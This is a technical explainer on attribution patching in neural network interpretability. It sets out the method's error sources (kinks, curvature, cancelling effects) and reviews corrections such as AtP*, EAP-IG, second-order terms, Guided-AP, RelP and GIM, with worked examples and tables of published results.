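Activation patching is a standard way to measure how much an internal component contributes to a network's output. The component can be a neuron, a layer or an attention head, which is a part of a transformer that moves information between words. The method compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". Researchers call the input that shows the behaviour of interest, here the Barcelona prompt, "clean" and the other "corrupted". They run the network on both, then run it on the clean input again, replacing one component's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the probability of "Spain" falls, the component matters for that answer.

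Testing a component takes a separate forward pass, so it is impractical to test every small component of a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one gradient. Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a, and let a′ be that component's activation in the other run. The first-order Taylor approximation is

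M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a)·(gradient of M at a)

so the estimated effect of the patch is the change in activation times the gradient. Apart from its sign, this is gradient×input with the other run's activation as the reference value instead of zero.

For n components, activation patching takes n + 2 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of n, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates the speedup for GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. Activation patching takes 120,000 forward passes to patch each attention head at each position. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four and is about 30,000 times as fast.

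In the small network, x2 can represent the patched component. Suppose x1 is 0.8 in both runs, while x2 is 0.6 in the original run and 0 in the patched run.

| Gradient taken from | Slope | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, patching in 0 | 3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Patched run, restoring 0.6 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.4 |

Both errors come from the kink at x2 = 0.2, where the slope changes from 3 to 1. The estimate from the original run uses a slope of 3 for the last 0.2 of the change, where the slope is 1, so it is too large by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The estimate from the patched run uses a slope of 1 for the first 0.4, where the slope is 3, so it is too small by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With a single kink, the sizes of the two errors add up to the jump in slope times the size of the patch, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The position of the kink determines how this total divides between them, so neither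 run always gives the more accurate estimate.

### Which run to patch

Attribution patching takes the gradient from the run that receives the patch. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run to find components sufficient to restore the clean answer. Kramár and colleagues patch corrupted activations into the clean run to find components necessary for the clean answer.

These effects can differ even when every estimate is exact. Suppose the output is ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. Patching a = 0 into the clean run lowers the output from 1 to 0, but patching a = 1 into the corrupted run leaves the output at 0 because b is still 0. Attribution patching estimates both changes correctly, as −1 and 0. A disagreement between the two directions therefore does not by itself indicate an error, and the choice between them should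 depend on whether the user cares about necessity or sufficiency.

The direction of patching can also affect accuracy. On one task, Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse when they patched clean activations into the corrupted run. They have no satisfactory explanation for this.

### What the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues did the first systematic study of attribution patching. They used language models from the Pythia family with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and patched either single neurons or the parts of attention heads, separately at each token position. One pair of prompts was the Barcelona and Beijing example. Another pair consisted of "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the answer is Jessica, and a corrupted version in which Ashley gives the drink and the answer is Michael.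 They also used a pair of unrelated text fragments and two larger sets, one of 120 pairs about names and one of 100 pairs about the choice between "a" and "an".

They used the estimates to decide which components to patch first. They patched components one by one, in order of estimated effect, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. A false positive adds only one pass, whereas a false negative can stay hidden unless someone patches every component. By this measure, attribution patching clearly beat the alternatives, which included patching components in random order and in groups. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated text fragments. The study tested the ranking and not the sizes of the estimates, so it does not show that a component with an estimated effect of 0.5 has a true effect close to 0.5.

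Many of the false negatives came from flat regions, like the one around (0.2, 0.3) in the small network, where the estimate is zero even for a patch that would turn a unit on. Attention in a transformer also has flat regions. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with a key vector at each position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid of its score. At a score of 5, the weight is 0.993 and the curve is almost flat. If a patch lowers the score to 0, the weight falls by 0.493, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.033.

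Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the softmax exactly to get the attention weights that the patched query or key would produce. They then multiply the change in these weights by the output's gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On Pythia-12B with the Barcelona prompt, the method removed many of the false negatives among queries and keys.

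For neurons, they avoid a similar problem by using the activation after the nonlinearity. In the small network, when x2 goes from 0.6 to 0, the sum unit's pre-activation goes from 0.4 to −0.2. The output's slope with respect to the pre-activation is 2, so the estimated effect is −1.2. The unit's output goes from 0.4 to 0, which gives −0.8, the exact effect of patching this unit. The difference unit's output rises from 0.2 to 0.8, with an effect of −0.6, and the two effects add up to the true change of −1.4. These estimates are exact because nothing after the two units is nonlinear. In a deep network, the patch can still push later units across their kinks.

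### Cancelling effects and GradDrop

Other false negatives arise when a component's direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. In a transformer, a component acts directly through the running sum to which every layer adds its result, and indirectly by changing what later layers do. When the combined effect is small, a small error in estimating either part can hide the component.

Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

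GradDrop, the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, breaks up the cancellation:

1. Choose one layer and set the gradient that flows back through it to zero, leaving the routes around it intact.
2. Recompute the estimate for every component.
3. Repeat for each of the L layers, add up the absolute values of the estimates, and divide by L − 1.

The divisor is L − 1 because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is dropped. Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and one later layer carries the whole indirect effect. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10, and dropping any of the nine other layers gives 0.1, so the score is 10.9/10 = 1.09. The score is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, but the component now ranks high enough for someone to test it.

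GradDrop needs L backward passes. The improved method, AtP\*, combines it with the recomputed softmax. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose ranks GradDrop corrected most. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helps less when averaging over many prompts, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a clear effect on another.

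### Checking for missed components

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They patch many random subsets of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that do not. The difference estimates the component's own effect, and a significance test turns it into an upper bound. In their examples, they apply the check to all components outside the top 1,024 to bound, at a chosen confidence level, the largest effect that the ranking could have missed.

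The check assumes that the effects of different components are roughly additive. They are not in the small network, where removing both inputs lowers the output less than removing x2 alone. Using small subsets reduces the problem, because two interacting components are then rarely in the same subset. Under a simple model of pairwise interactions, the bias is proportional to the probability of including each component.

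### Kinks and smooth curvature

The language models in these studies use smooth activation functions, mostly GELU or SiLU, so their errors do not come from kinks in the strict sense. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the small network shows how the two kinds of error differ. Both estimates in the table use the gradient at (0.8, 0.6).

| Change in x2 | ReLU: true | ReLU: estimated | SiLU: true | SiLU: estimated |
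|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.575 | −0.597 |
| −0.6 | −1.40 | −1.80 | −1.101 | −1.193 |

With ReLU, the estimate is exact until the patch crosses a kink, and then the error grows in proportion to the distance beyond the kink. With SiLU, every patch has some error, and doubling the size of the patch roughly quadruples the error, from 0.021 to 0.092.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive this behaviour from the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a patch d, the error is ½·d·H·d plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Their bound on the remainder assumes that H changes at a limited rate along the patch, which rules out kinks. In a ReLU network, H is zero inside every region, and the whole error comes from jumps in the gradient between regions. A second-order correction at (0.8, 0.6) would therefore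 leave the estimate of −1.8 unchanged.

When a patch is large, the gradient estimate can fail for a smooth unit in much the same way as for a ReLU unit. If a patch moves a SiLU unit's pre-activation from −5 to 5, the unit's output rises by 5. The slope at −5 is about −0.027, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.27. A ReLU unit's output would also rise by 5, but its gradient predicts no change. The SiLU unit's curvature at −5 gives little indication of this error.

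Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects in each test. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model | Names | Facts | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18 | – | 44 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 69 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 | 42 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 52 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 53 | 20 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. The errors were largest on the facts task in every model tested on it. Part of the difference from the names task may come from the corruption, because Zhang and Wang swapped names there but inserted a random token in the other two tasks. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also reports that many components' errors share the same sign on a single prompt, so the errors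 do not cancel when the estimates are added up.

No one appears to have published measurements of attribution patching's accuracy on ReLU language models such as Meta's OPT. These models also have curvature from softmax and normalisation, so to isolate the effect of ReLU switching, an experiment would have to compare patches that switch many ReLU units with patches of similar size that switch few. The same question arises when sparse autoencoders are used with smooth models, because the autoencoders' features switch on and off.

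Larger components are harder to estimate. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with activation patching for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the first feed-forward layer and the residual stream, which is the running sum of all earlier layers' results. He suspected layer normalisation, which rescales the whole stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this idea on a GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without normalisation and reports very similar estimates with and without it, so normalisation is probably not the main cause.

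Estimated effects can agree well with true effects in one model but not in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, their correlation was 0.95. In π0.5, when a direction in the instruction changed, the true effect was negative, but the estimate was positive and larger than for any other kind of change.

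### From estimates to circuits

Researchers use these estimates to find circuits, which are small sets of connected components that carry out a task. The connections, or edges, far outnumber the components. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and some ways of counting give more than 30,000. Edge attribution patching scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores and call the resulting network the circuit.

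*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that attribution patching recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an earlier method that uses real activation patching. The paper's explanation is that the estimates can separate important edges from the rest without being extremely accurate. In the names task, only six edges outside the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand had scores beyond ±0.25.

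The errors matter most near the cut-off for selecting components. In Zhang and Wang's example, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. A circuit made of the 20 top-ranked heads would omit it, and patching only those heads would not reveal the omission. Nanda therefore recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing them more rigorously.

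### How repeatable the circuits are

Researchers usually use a circuit to explain a task rather than a single prompt, so they average the attribution scores over a dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how much the result depends on the data and the settings.

Even when every edge of GPT-2 Small was patched exactly, separately for each input, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The estimates were smaller than the true effects on average, but shrinking every effect by the same factor would not change the ratio of standard deviation to mean, so the estimates must be off by different factors on different inputs.

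They then built circuits with EAP-IG, a variant that averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, much as integrated gradients do. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and found a circuit for each sample. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The percentage is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

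| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 (11%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.34 (69%) |
| Greater-than | – | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. A repeatable circuit can still be wrong. The verb-agreement circuits were the most repeatable in both Llama models, but they disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the inputs.

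Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They take this to suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. The comparison is uncertain because, on the names task, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs after resampling but 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the datasets probably differed in other ways.

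Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the greater-than task in the Instruct model, Méloux and colleagues changed how they averaged the scores and which replacement activations they used, and the overlap with their reference circuit fell to 0.086. One circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of inputs, so agreement with the model was not enough to tell which one was right.

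More accurate gradients would remove only part of this instability, because exact effects also vary between inputs and any cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a different set of edges. The overlap measure counts every edge equally, so some of the variation may involve only borderline edges. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in the table, only verb agreement in GPT-2 Small reaches 0.8.

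## Correcting attribution-patching estimates

In the small network, changing x2 from 0.6 to 0 lowers the output by 1.4, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 1.8 because it uses the slope at 0.6 for the whole distance. Researchers have proposed several corrections for such errors. To be useful, a correction must take less computation than activation patching, which gives the exact effect of one component in one forward pass. Some of the proposed corrections don't meet this requirement.

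### Integrated gradients along the patch

The most direct correction is to average the gradient along the patch instead of taking it at one end. As x2 falls from 0.6 to 0, the slope is 3 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 7/3. Multiplying by the change of −0.6 gives −1.4, the exact effect. By completeness, when only one component changes, its score equals the change in output, even if the path crosses kinks.

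This correction takes a lot of compute, because each component has its own path and each point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. Zhang and Wang put the total for one task at about 25 GPU-days. Activation patching gets the exact answers from 1,024 forward passes, so the correction has little practical use for single components.

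*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which needs much less compute because it moves all components together. It runs the network on several inputs between the clean and the corrupted one, averages each component's gradient over these runs, and multiplies the average by the total change in that component's activation. Using ten inputs takes ten forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of components. The circuits EAP-IG found reproduced the full model's behaviour more closely than those from edge attribution patching.

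However, EAP-IG divides the effect of changing the components together among them, rather than estimating the effect of patching each one alone. Suppose the output is a·b, and a and b are both 1 in one run and 0 in the other. Starting from the first run, setting either one alone to 0 lowers the output by 1. On the joint path, a and b shrink together, so the average gradient for each is 0.5 and each gets a score of −0.5, half of the joint change of −1.

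EAP-IG can also be inaccurate when an activation moves at an uneven rate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the gradient at each step should be weighted by how far the activation moved in that step, as in an older method called conductance. Suppose a component computes y = x² and the output is y². Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and conductance gives y a score of 1. EAP-IG gives it 2/3 because it weights all steps equally, including the early ones, where y hardly moves and the gradient is small.

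### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor expansion to the estimate:

corrected estimate = d·(gradient) + ½·d·H·d

As before, d is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Differentiating the product of d and the gradient in a second backward pass gives H·d without building H. In the SiLU version of the small network, the second-derivative term changes the estimate from −1.193 to −1.115, which reduces the error from 0.092 to 0.014.

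H has to capture the curvature of the whole network after the patch. Using only the curvature of the patched neuron's activation function would take less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the neuron's curvature left an error of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate gives a reliability score:

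reliability score = |½·d·H·d| / |d·(gradient)|

In the SiLU example, the score is 0.078/1.193 = 0.065, close to the actual relative error of 0.077. A score near 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose relative error exceeded 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, and 36% of those flagged had a relative error above 50%.

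One correction step can make the estimate for a large patch worse. For the SiLU unit whose pre-activation goes from −5 to 5, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.27 instead of a rise of 5. The curvature at −5 is also slightly negative, so the corrected estimate is a fall of 1.24, though the reliability score of 3.7 flags the problem. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a multi-step version, which splits the patch into K equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each. With five steps, it predicts a rise of 4.99. For smooth functions, they prove that the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

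The table shows how the corrections change their error percentages for the five attention heads with the largest true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
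| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

On the names task in Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the error more than doubles after one step, as in the SiLU example. Five steps reduce the error to only about four percentage points below the uncorrected level.

With enough points, integrated gradients along each head's own patch should have no error, but errors remain. On the facts task, the errors of two different methods both stop falling near 41%. On the names task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Curvature along the patch therefore probably does not explain most of the remaining error. A mismatch between the patch in the calculation and the patch in the exact measurement, for instance in the token positions they cover, would produce this pattern.

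The correction can still change which components are included in a circuit. Attribution patching ranks L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2), a head for repeated names, only 27th. It estimates the head's effect at 0.174, while the true effect is 0.765. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads includes it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold of 0.3, so the score correctly flags the head. However, the score does not measure how wrong the estimate is, and the actual relative error is 3.4.

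For neurons in Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35% for values before the activation function and 4.3% for values after it. The correction reduced the 35% error to 12% but hardly changed the 4.3% error. Patching after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues recommend, is therefore more accurate than correcting an estimate made before it.

### What the second derivative costs

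The correction is fast only when one calculation covers all components. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 for plain attribution patching. But H·d then includes interactions between components as well as each component's own curvature. In the example with output a·b, the gradient estimate of −1 for patching a alone is already exact, because the output is linear in a. The joint calculation adds half of the interaction between a and b, which changes the estimate to −0.5, the same as the EAP-IG score.

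Correcting each component separately avoids this but removes the computational saving. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because the exact measurements ran in batches of 16.

### Why the correction fails at a kink

In the ReLU network, the correction leaves the estimate at −1.8, because the second derivative is zero inside a linear region. The reliability score is therefore also zero, the best possible value, even though the estimate is off by 0.4.

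The five-step version becomes a sum of gradients multiplied by the step size. Its steps start at x2 = 0.6, 0.48, 0.36, 0.24 and 0.12, where the slopes are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1. Multiplying their sum, 13, by the step of −0.12 gives −1.56. The remaining error of 0.16 comes from the fourth step, which crosses the kink at 0.2 but uses a slope of 3 throughout.

| Estimate for x2 from 0.6 to 0 | ReLU | SiLU |
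|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −1.80 | −1.19 |
| Second derivative, one step | −1.80 | −1.12 |
| Second derivative, five steps | −1.56 | −1.10 |
| Integrated gradients along the patch | −1.40 | −1.10 |
| True effect | −1.40 | −1.10 |

Increasing the number of steps K reduces the error, but slowly. The kink lies inside one step, so the error is at most the jump in slope (here 2) times the length of that step (0.6/K). This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K, not 1/K².

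None of this contradicts Zhang and Wang's theorem, because its smoothness assumption excludes kinks. Their experiments don't cover networks with kinks either, since they tested only models with smooth activation functions.

They also tested the correction on the features of a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder attached to GPT-2, where it reduced the average error by 81% to 86%. The uncorrected estimates already had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects. In this test, the patch changes a feature's value directly, so only GPT-2's smooth layers lie between the patch and the output. A patch made before the autoencoder could switch features on or off, and the second derivative would not reflect that.

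### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues propose Guided-AP, which corrects attribution-patching estimates without using second derivatives. It measures the effects of a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others. This works because the errors for many components on one prompt tend to share a sign.

The small network shows one way errors can come to share a sign. The sum unit has a positive output weight, so its kink bends the output upwards, and a linear estimate from any point can only underestimate the result of a patch that switches the unit on or off. In the example, the estimate of −1.8 is below the true −1.4. A unit with a negative output weight causes errors of the opposite sign.

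For one prompt, the procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of every component by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure 64 components exactly, drawn at random and equally from the groups.
3. Spend the rest of the budget, 192 measurements in the main experiments, on the components with the largest estimates.
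4. Take the median error of the 64 sampled components and add it to every estimate that has no exact measurement.

The median error has to come from a random sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues took it from the components with the largest estimates instead, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings, because those components are not typical of the rest.

These results compare the methods on the names task, using single layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The error in the table is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, so it is not comparable with the percentages for the five most important heads.

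| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Second derivative, one step, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 |
| Second derivative, five steps, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP, 256 exact measurements | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125 |

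Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer. It also left almost as much error as the one-step version, probably because most of the remaining error came from the thousands of neurons that neither version corrected. Guided-AP does better because its shift applies to all of them.

In the main experiments on this model, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time on exact measurements alone. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B. Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. On the names task, exact measurement alone took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP to bring the error below 1%. On a verb-agreement task, 32 exact measurements were enough to reach the same target, and Guided-AP was slower.

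A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's estimated average effect over a dataset. On a facts task, it reduced the error of these averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because the method measured each component on the prompts where its estimate was large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical.

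The single-prompt version doesn't require a smooth model, since an exact measurement includes the effect of any kinks the patch crosses. But its benefit depends on the errors having the same sign, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on smooth models. It is unknown whether the errors have the same sign as often in a ReLU model.

### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods use about as much compute as attribution patching but change the rules for computing the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its backward pass treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant. It does the same with the factor that multiplies the input in SiLU and GELU, much as Golden did to reproduce a language model's output. It also halves the gradient where two activations multiply each other.

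A frozen slope reproduces a unit's value exactly, so it also gives the exact change when a patch sets the unit's input to zero. For small changes, the true slope, which the gradient uses, is more accurate. In the SiLU version of the small network, frozen slopes predict a change of −1.05 for the full patch, closer to the actual −1.10 than the gradient's −1.19. For a patch half as large, they predict −0.52, further from the actual −0.58 than the gradient's −0.60.

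ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and this factor is already constant within a region. Freezing it changes nothing, so RelP also predicts −1.8 in the running example.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 prompts from the names task. Across eight models and three kinds of component, RelP had the higher correlation with activation patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, where RelP's correlation was 0.962 and attribution patching's was 0.979. The largest gain was for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains were smaller in Qwen2-7B, where RelP reached only 0.55 to 0.62. A correlation does not show whether the estimates are the right size, because halving all the estimates would leave the correlation unchanged.

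RelP also does well at finding circuits. Arora and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B to find neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects. It outperformed integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely.

GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), is designed to account for interactions between components rather than to estimate the effect of a single patch. Suppose an attention head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output does not change. Suppressing only the second has no effect either, but suppressing both lowers the output. The gradient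 for each attention score is close to zero, and activation patching of one score would also find no effect. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

GIM recomputes the softmax in the backward pass at a temperature of 2 to recover the joint effect. The higher temperature makes the weights more equal. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.039. Suppressing the first position now moves some weight to a position with a different value, so the gradient no longer vanishes. Edin and colleagues chose this rule because it worked in experiments. They acknowledge that it assumes every patch affects all the interacting scores at once, which may be false.

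Like RelP, GIM freezes the normalisation divisor and halves the gradient at products. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which the query is 4x and the key is 5x, so their product is 20x². Changing x from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient predicts a drop of 360, so halving it gives the correct value. But halving is exact only for a patch to zero. If x changes from 3 to 2.9, the product drops by 11.8, while the gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6.

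### Which measure of success counts

The methods rank differently depending on whether we score their estimates for single components or the circuits built from them. The table shows the estimation errors and circuit scores for the names task. The errors are Zhang and Wang's percentages for the five most important heads. The circuit score is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. It comes from a public benchmark. Zhang and Wang ran the five-step correction on that benchmark, and Edin and colleagues ran the other methods.

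| Method | GPT-2: error | GPT-2: circuit score | Gemma-2-2B: error | Gemma-2-2B: circuit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18% | 1.20 | 17% | 1.29 |
| EAP-IG | – | 1.85 | – | 3.20 |
| Second derivative, five steps | 3% | 2.24 | 7% | 2.15 |
| GIM | 55% | 2.24 | 26% | 3.54 |

In GPT-2, GIM's error is 18 times that of the five-step correction, yet the two methods have the same circuit score. GIM also had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang do not regard this as a refutation of GIM, because it is meant to estimate a different quantity. Their results also vary with the components they count. In another comparison on Pythia-410M, which was not limited to the top five heads, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

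A high circuit score shows that the method found components that promote the right answer, but not that the circuit behaves like the full model. Circuits can score above 1, which means that they do better on the task than the full model, if they leave out components that work against the right answer. The benchmark also measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, and on that measure GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's lead on the circuit score may come from separating helpful from harmful components more reliably.

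A method's error on single patches is the right measure when the goal is to predict the effect of changing one head. Joint effects matter more for finding a circuit (a small set of components that carries out a task), because components that can replace one another all look unimportant when patched alone. The way to test a circuit is to run it and compare its outputs with the full model's.

### Screening, flagging and measuring

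Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching, flagging the doubtful estimates and correcting only those. Measuring the flagged components exactly seems better than correcting their estimates, because it was faster per component in the timings and also works at kinks.

1. **Screen.** Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching, using activations after the nonlinearity.
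2. **Flag.** Select the components with the largest estimates and those close to the cut-off for the circuit. In a smooth model, add those with a reliability score above 0.1 to 0.3, if the second backward pass is affordable. In a ReLU model this score is useless, so compare the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs instead. In the running example, the slopes of 3 and 1 give estimates of −1.8 and −0.6, which reveals the kink. The two gradients can also differ because other components changed between the runs, but a false alarm costs only one forward pass.
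3. **Sample.** Add about 64 components at random from the whole range of estimates. Both derivatives can be zero for a component that matters, such as a ReLU unit that is off in the clean run and has no gradient, and only a measurement chosen without regard to the estimate can reveal it.
4. **Measure.** Patch the flagged and sampled components exactly. If most of the sampled errors share a sign, add their median to the estimates that remain. If they do not, leave those estimates alone and report the typical size of the sampled errors with them.

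If only a handful of components among thousands matter, a sample of 64 will usually miss them, so a claim that nothing else matters needs a stronger check, such as the random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues. For attention heads, it may be simpler to patch every one. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so patching each at all positions at once takes 144 forward passes per prompt.

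## Predicting which sparse features an intervention switches on or off

Attribution patching estimates how an intervention changes the model's output. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also want to know how changing one feature affects the features at the next layer. A gradient can predict how strongly an active feature will respond, but in many autoencoders, most of the effect comes from features that turn on or off.

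### Kinks and jumps in the selection rule

An autoencoder's encoder computes a score for every feature. A selection rule (ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK) then turns the scores into coefficients, which weight the feature directions in the reconstruction.

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives these rules from different penalties on the coefficients. Suppose a feature has score u, and its coefficient v ≥ 0 is chosen to minimize ½(v − u)² plus a penalty.

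- With a penalty of λv, the best coefficient is u − λ if u is above λ, and 0 otherwise. This is ReLU with a shifted bias.
- With a fixed penalty of λ for any nonzero coefficient, keeping v = u costs λ and setting v = 0 costs u²/2. Keeping the score is better if u is above √(2λ), which gives JumpReLU.

When λ = 0.5 and the score rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the ReLU rule raises the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.51, while the JumpReLU rule raises it from 0 to 1.01. The ReLU coefficient has a kink at a score of 0.5, where the feature turns on, but it rises continuously from zero. The JumpReLU coefficient jumps by the full threshold when the feature turns on.

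TopK comes from limiting the number of nonzero coefficients to K. Its cutoff is the Kth largest score. When one feature overtakes another at the cutoff, its coefficient jumps from zero to about the cutoff value, while the other feature's coefficient drops from about that value to zero.

### Graphs of the features that are already on

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how features affect one another in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They wrote each activation as an autoencoder's reconstruction plus an error term, which is whatever the reconstruction misses. Every feature and every error term became a node in a graph. In the simplest case, an edge from a feature u to a later feature d has the weight

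(gradient of the output score with respect to d) × (derivative of d with respect to u) × (change in u)

with both derivatives taken on the clean input. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on matching verbs to their subjects. But if a ReLU feature d is off on the clean input, its derivative is zero and so is the weight of the edge, even when the change in u would turn d on.

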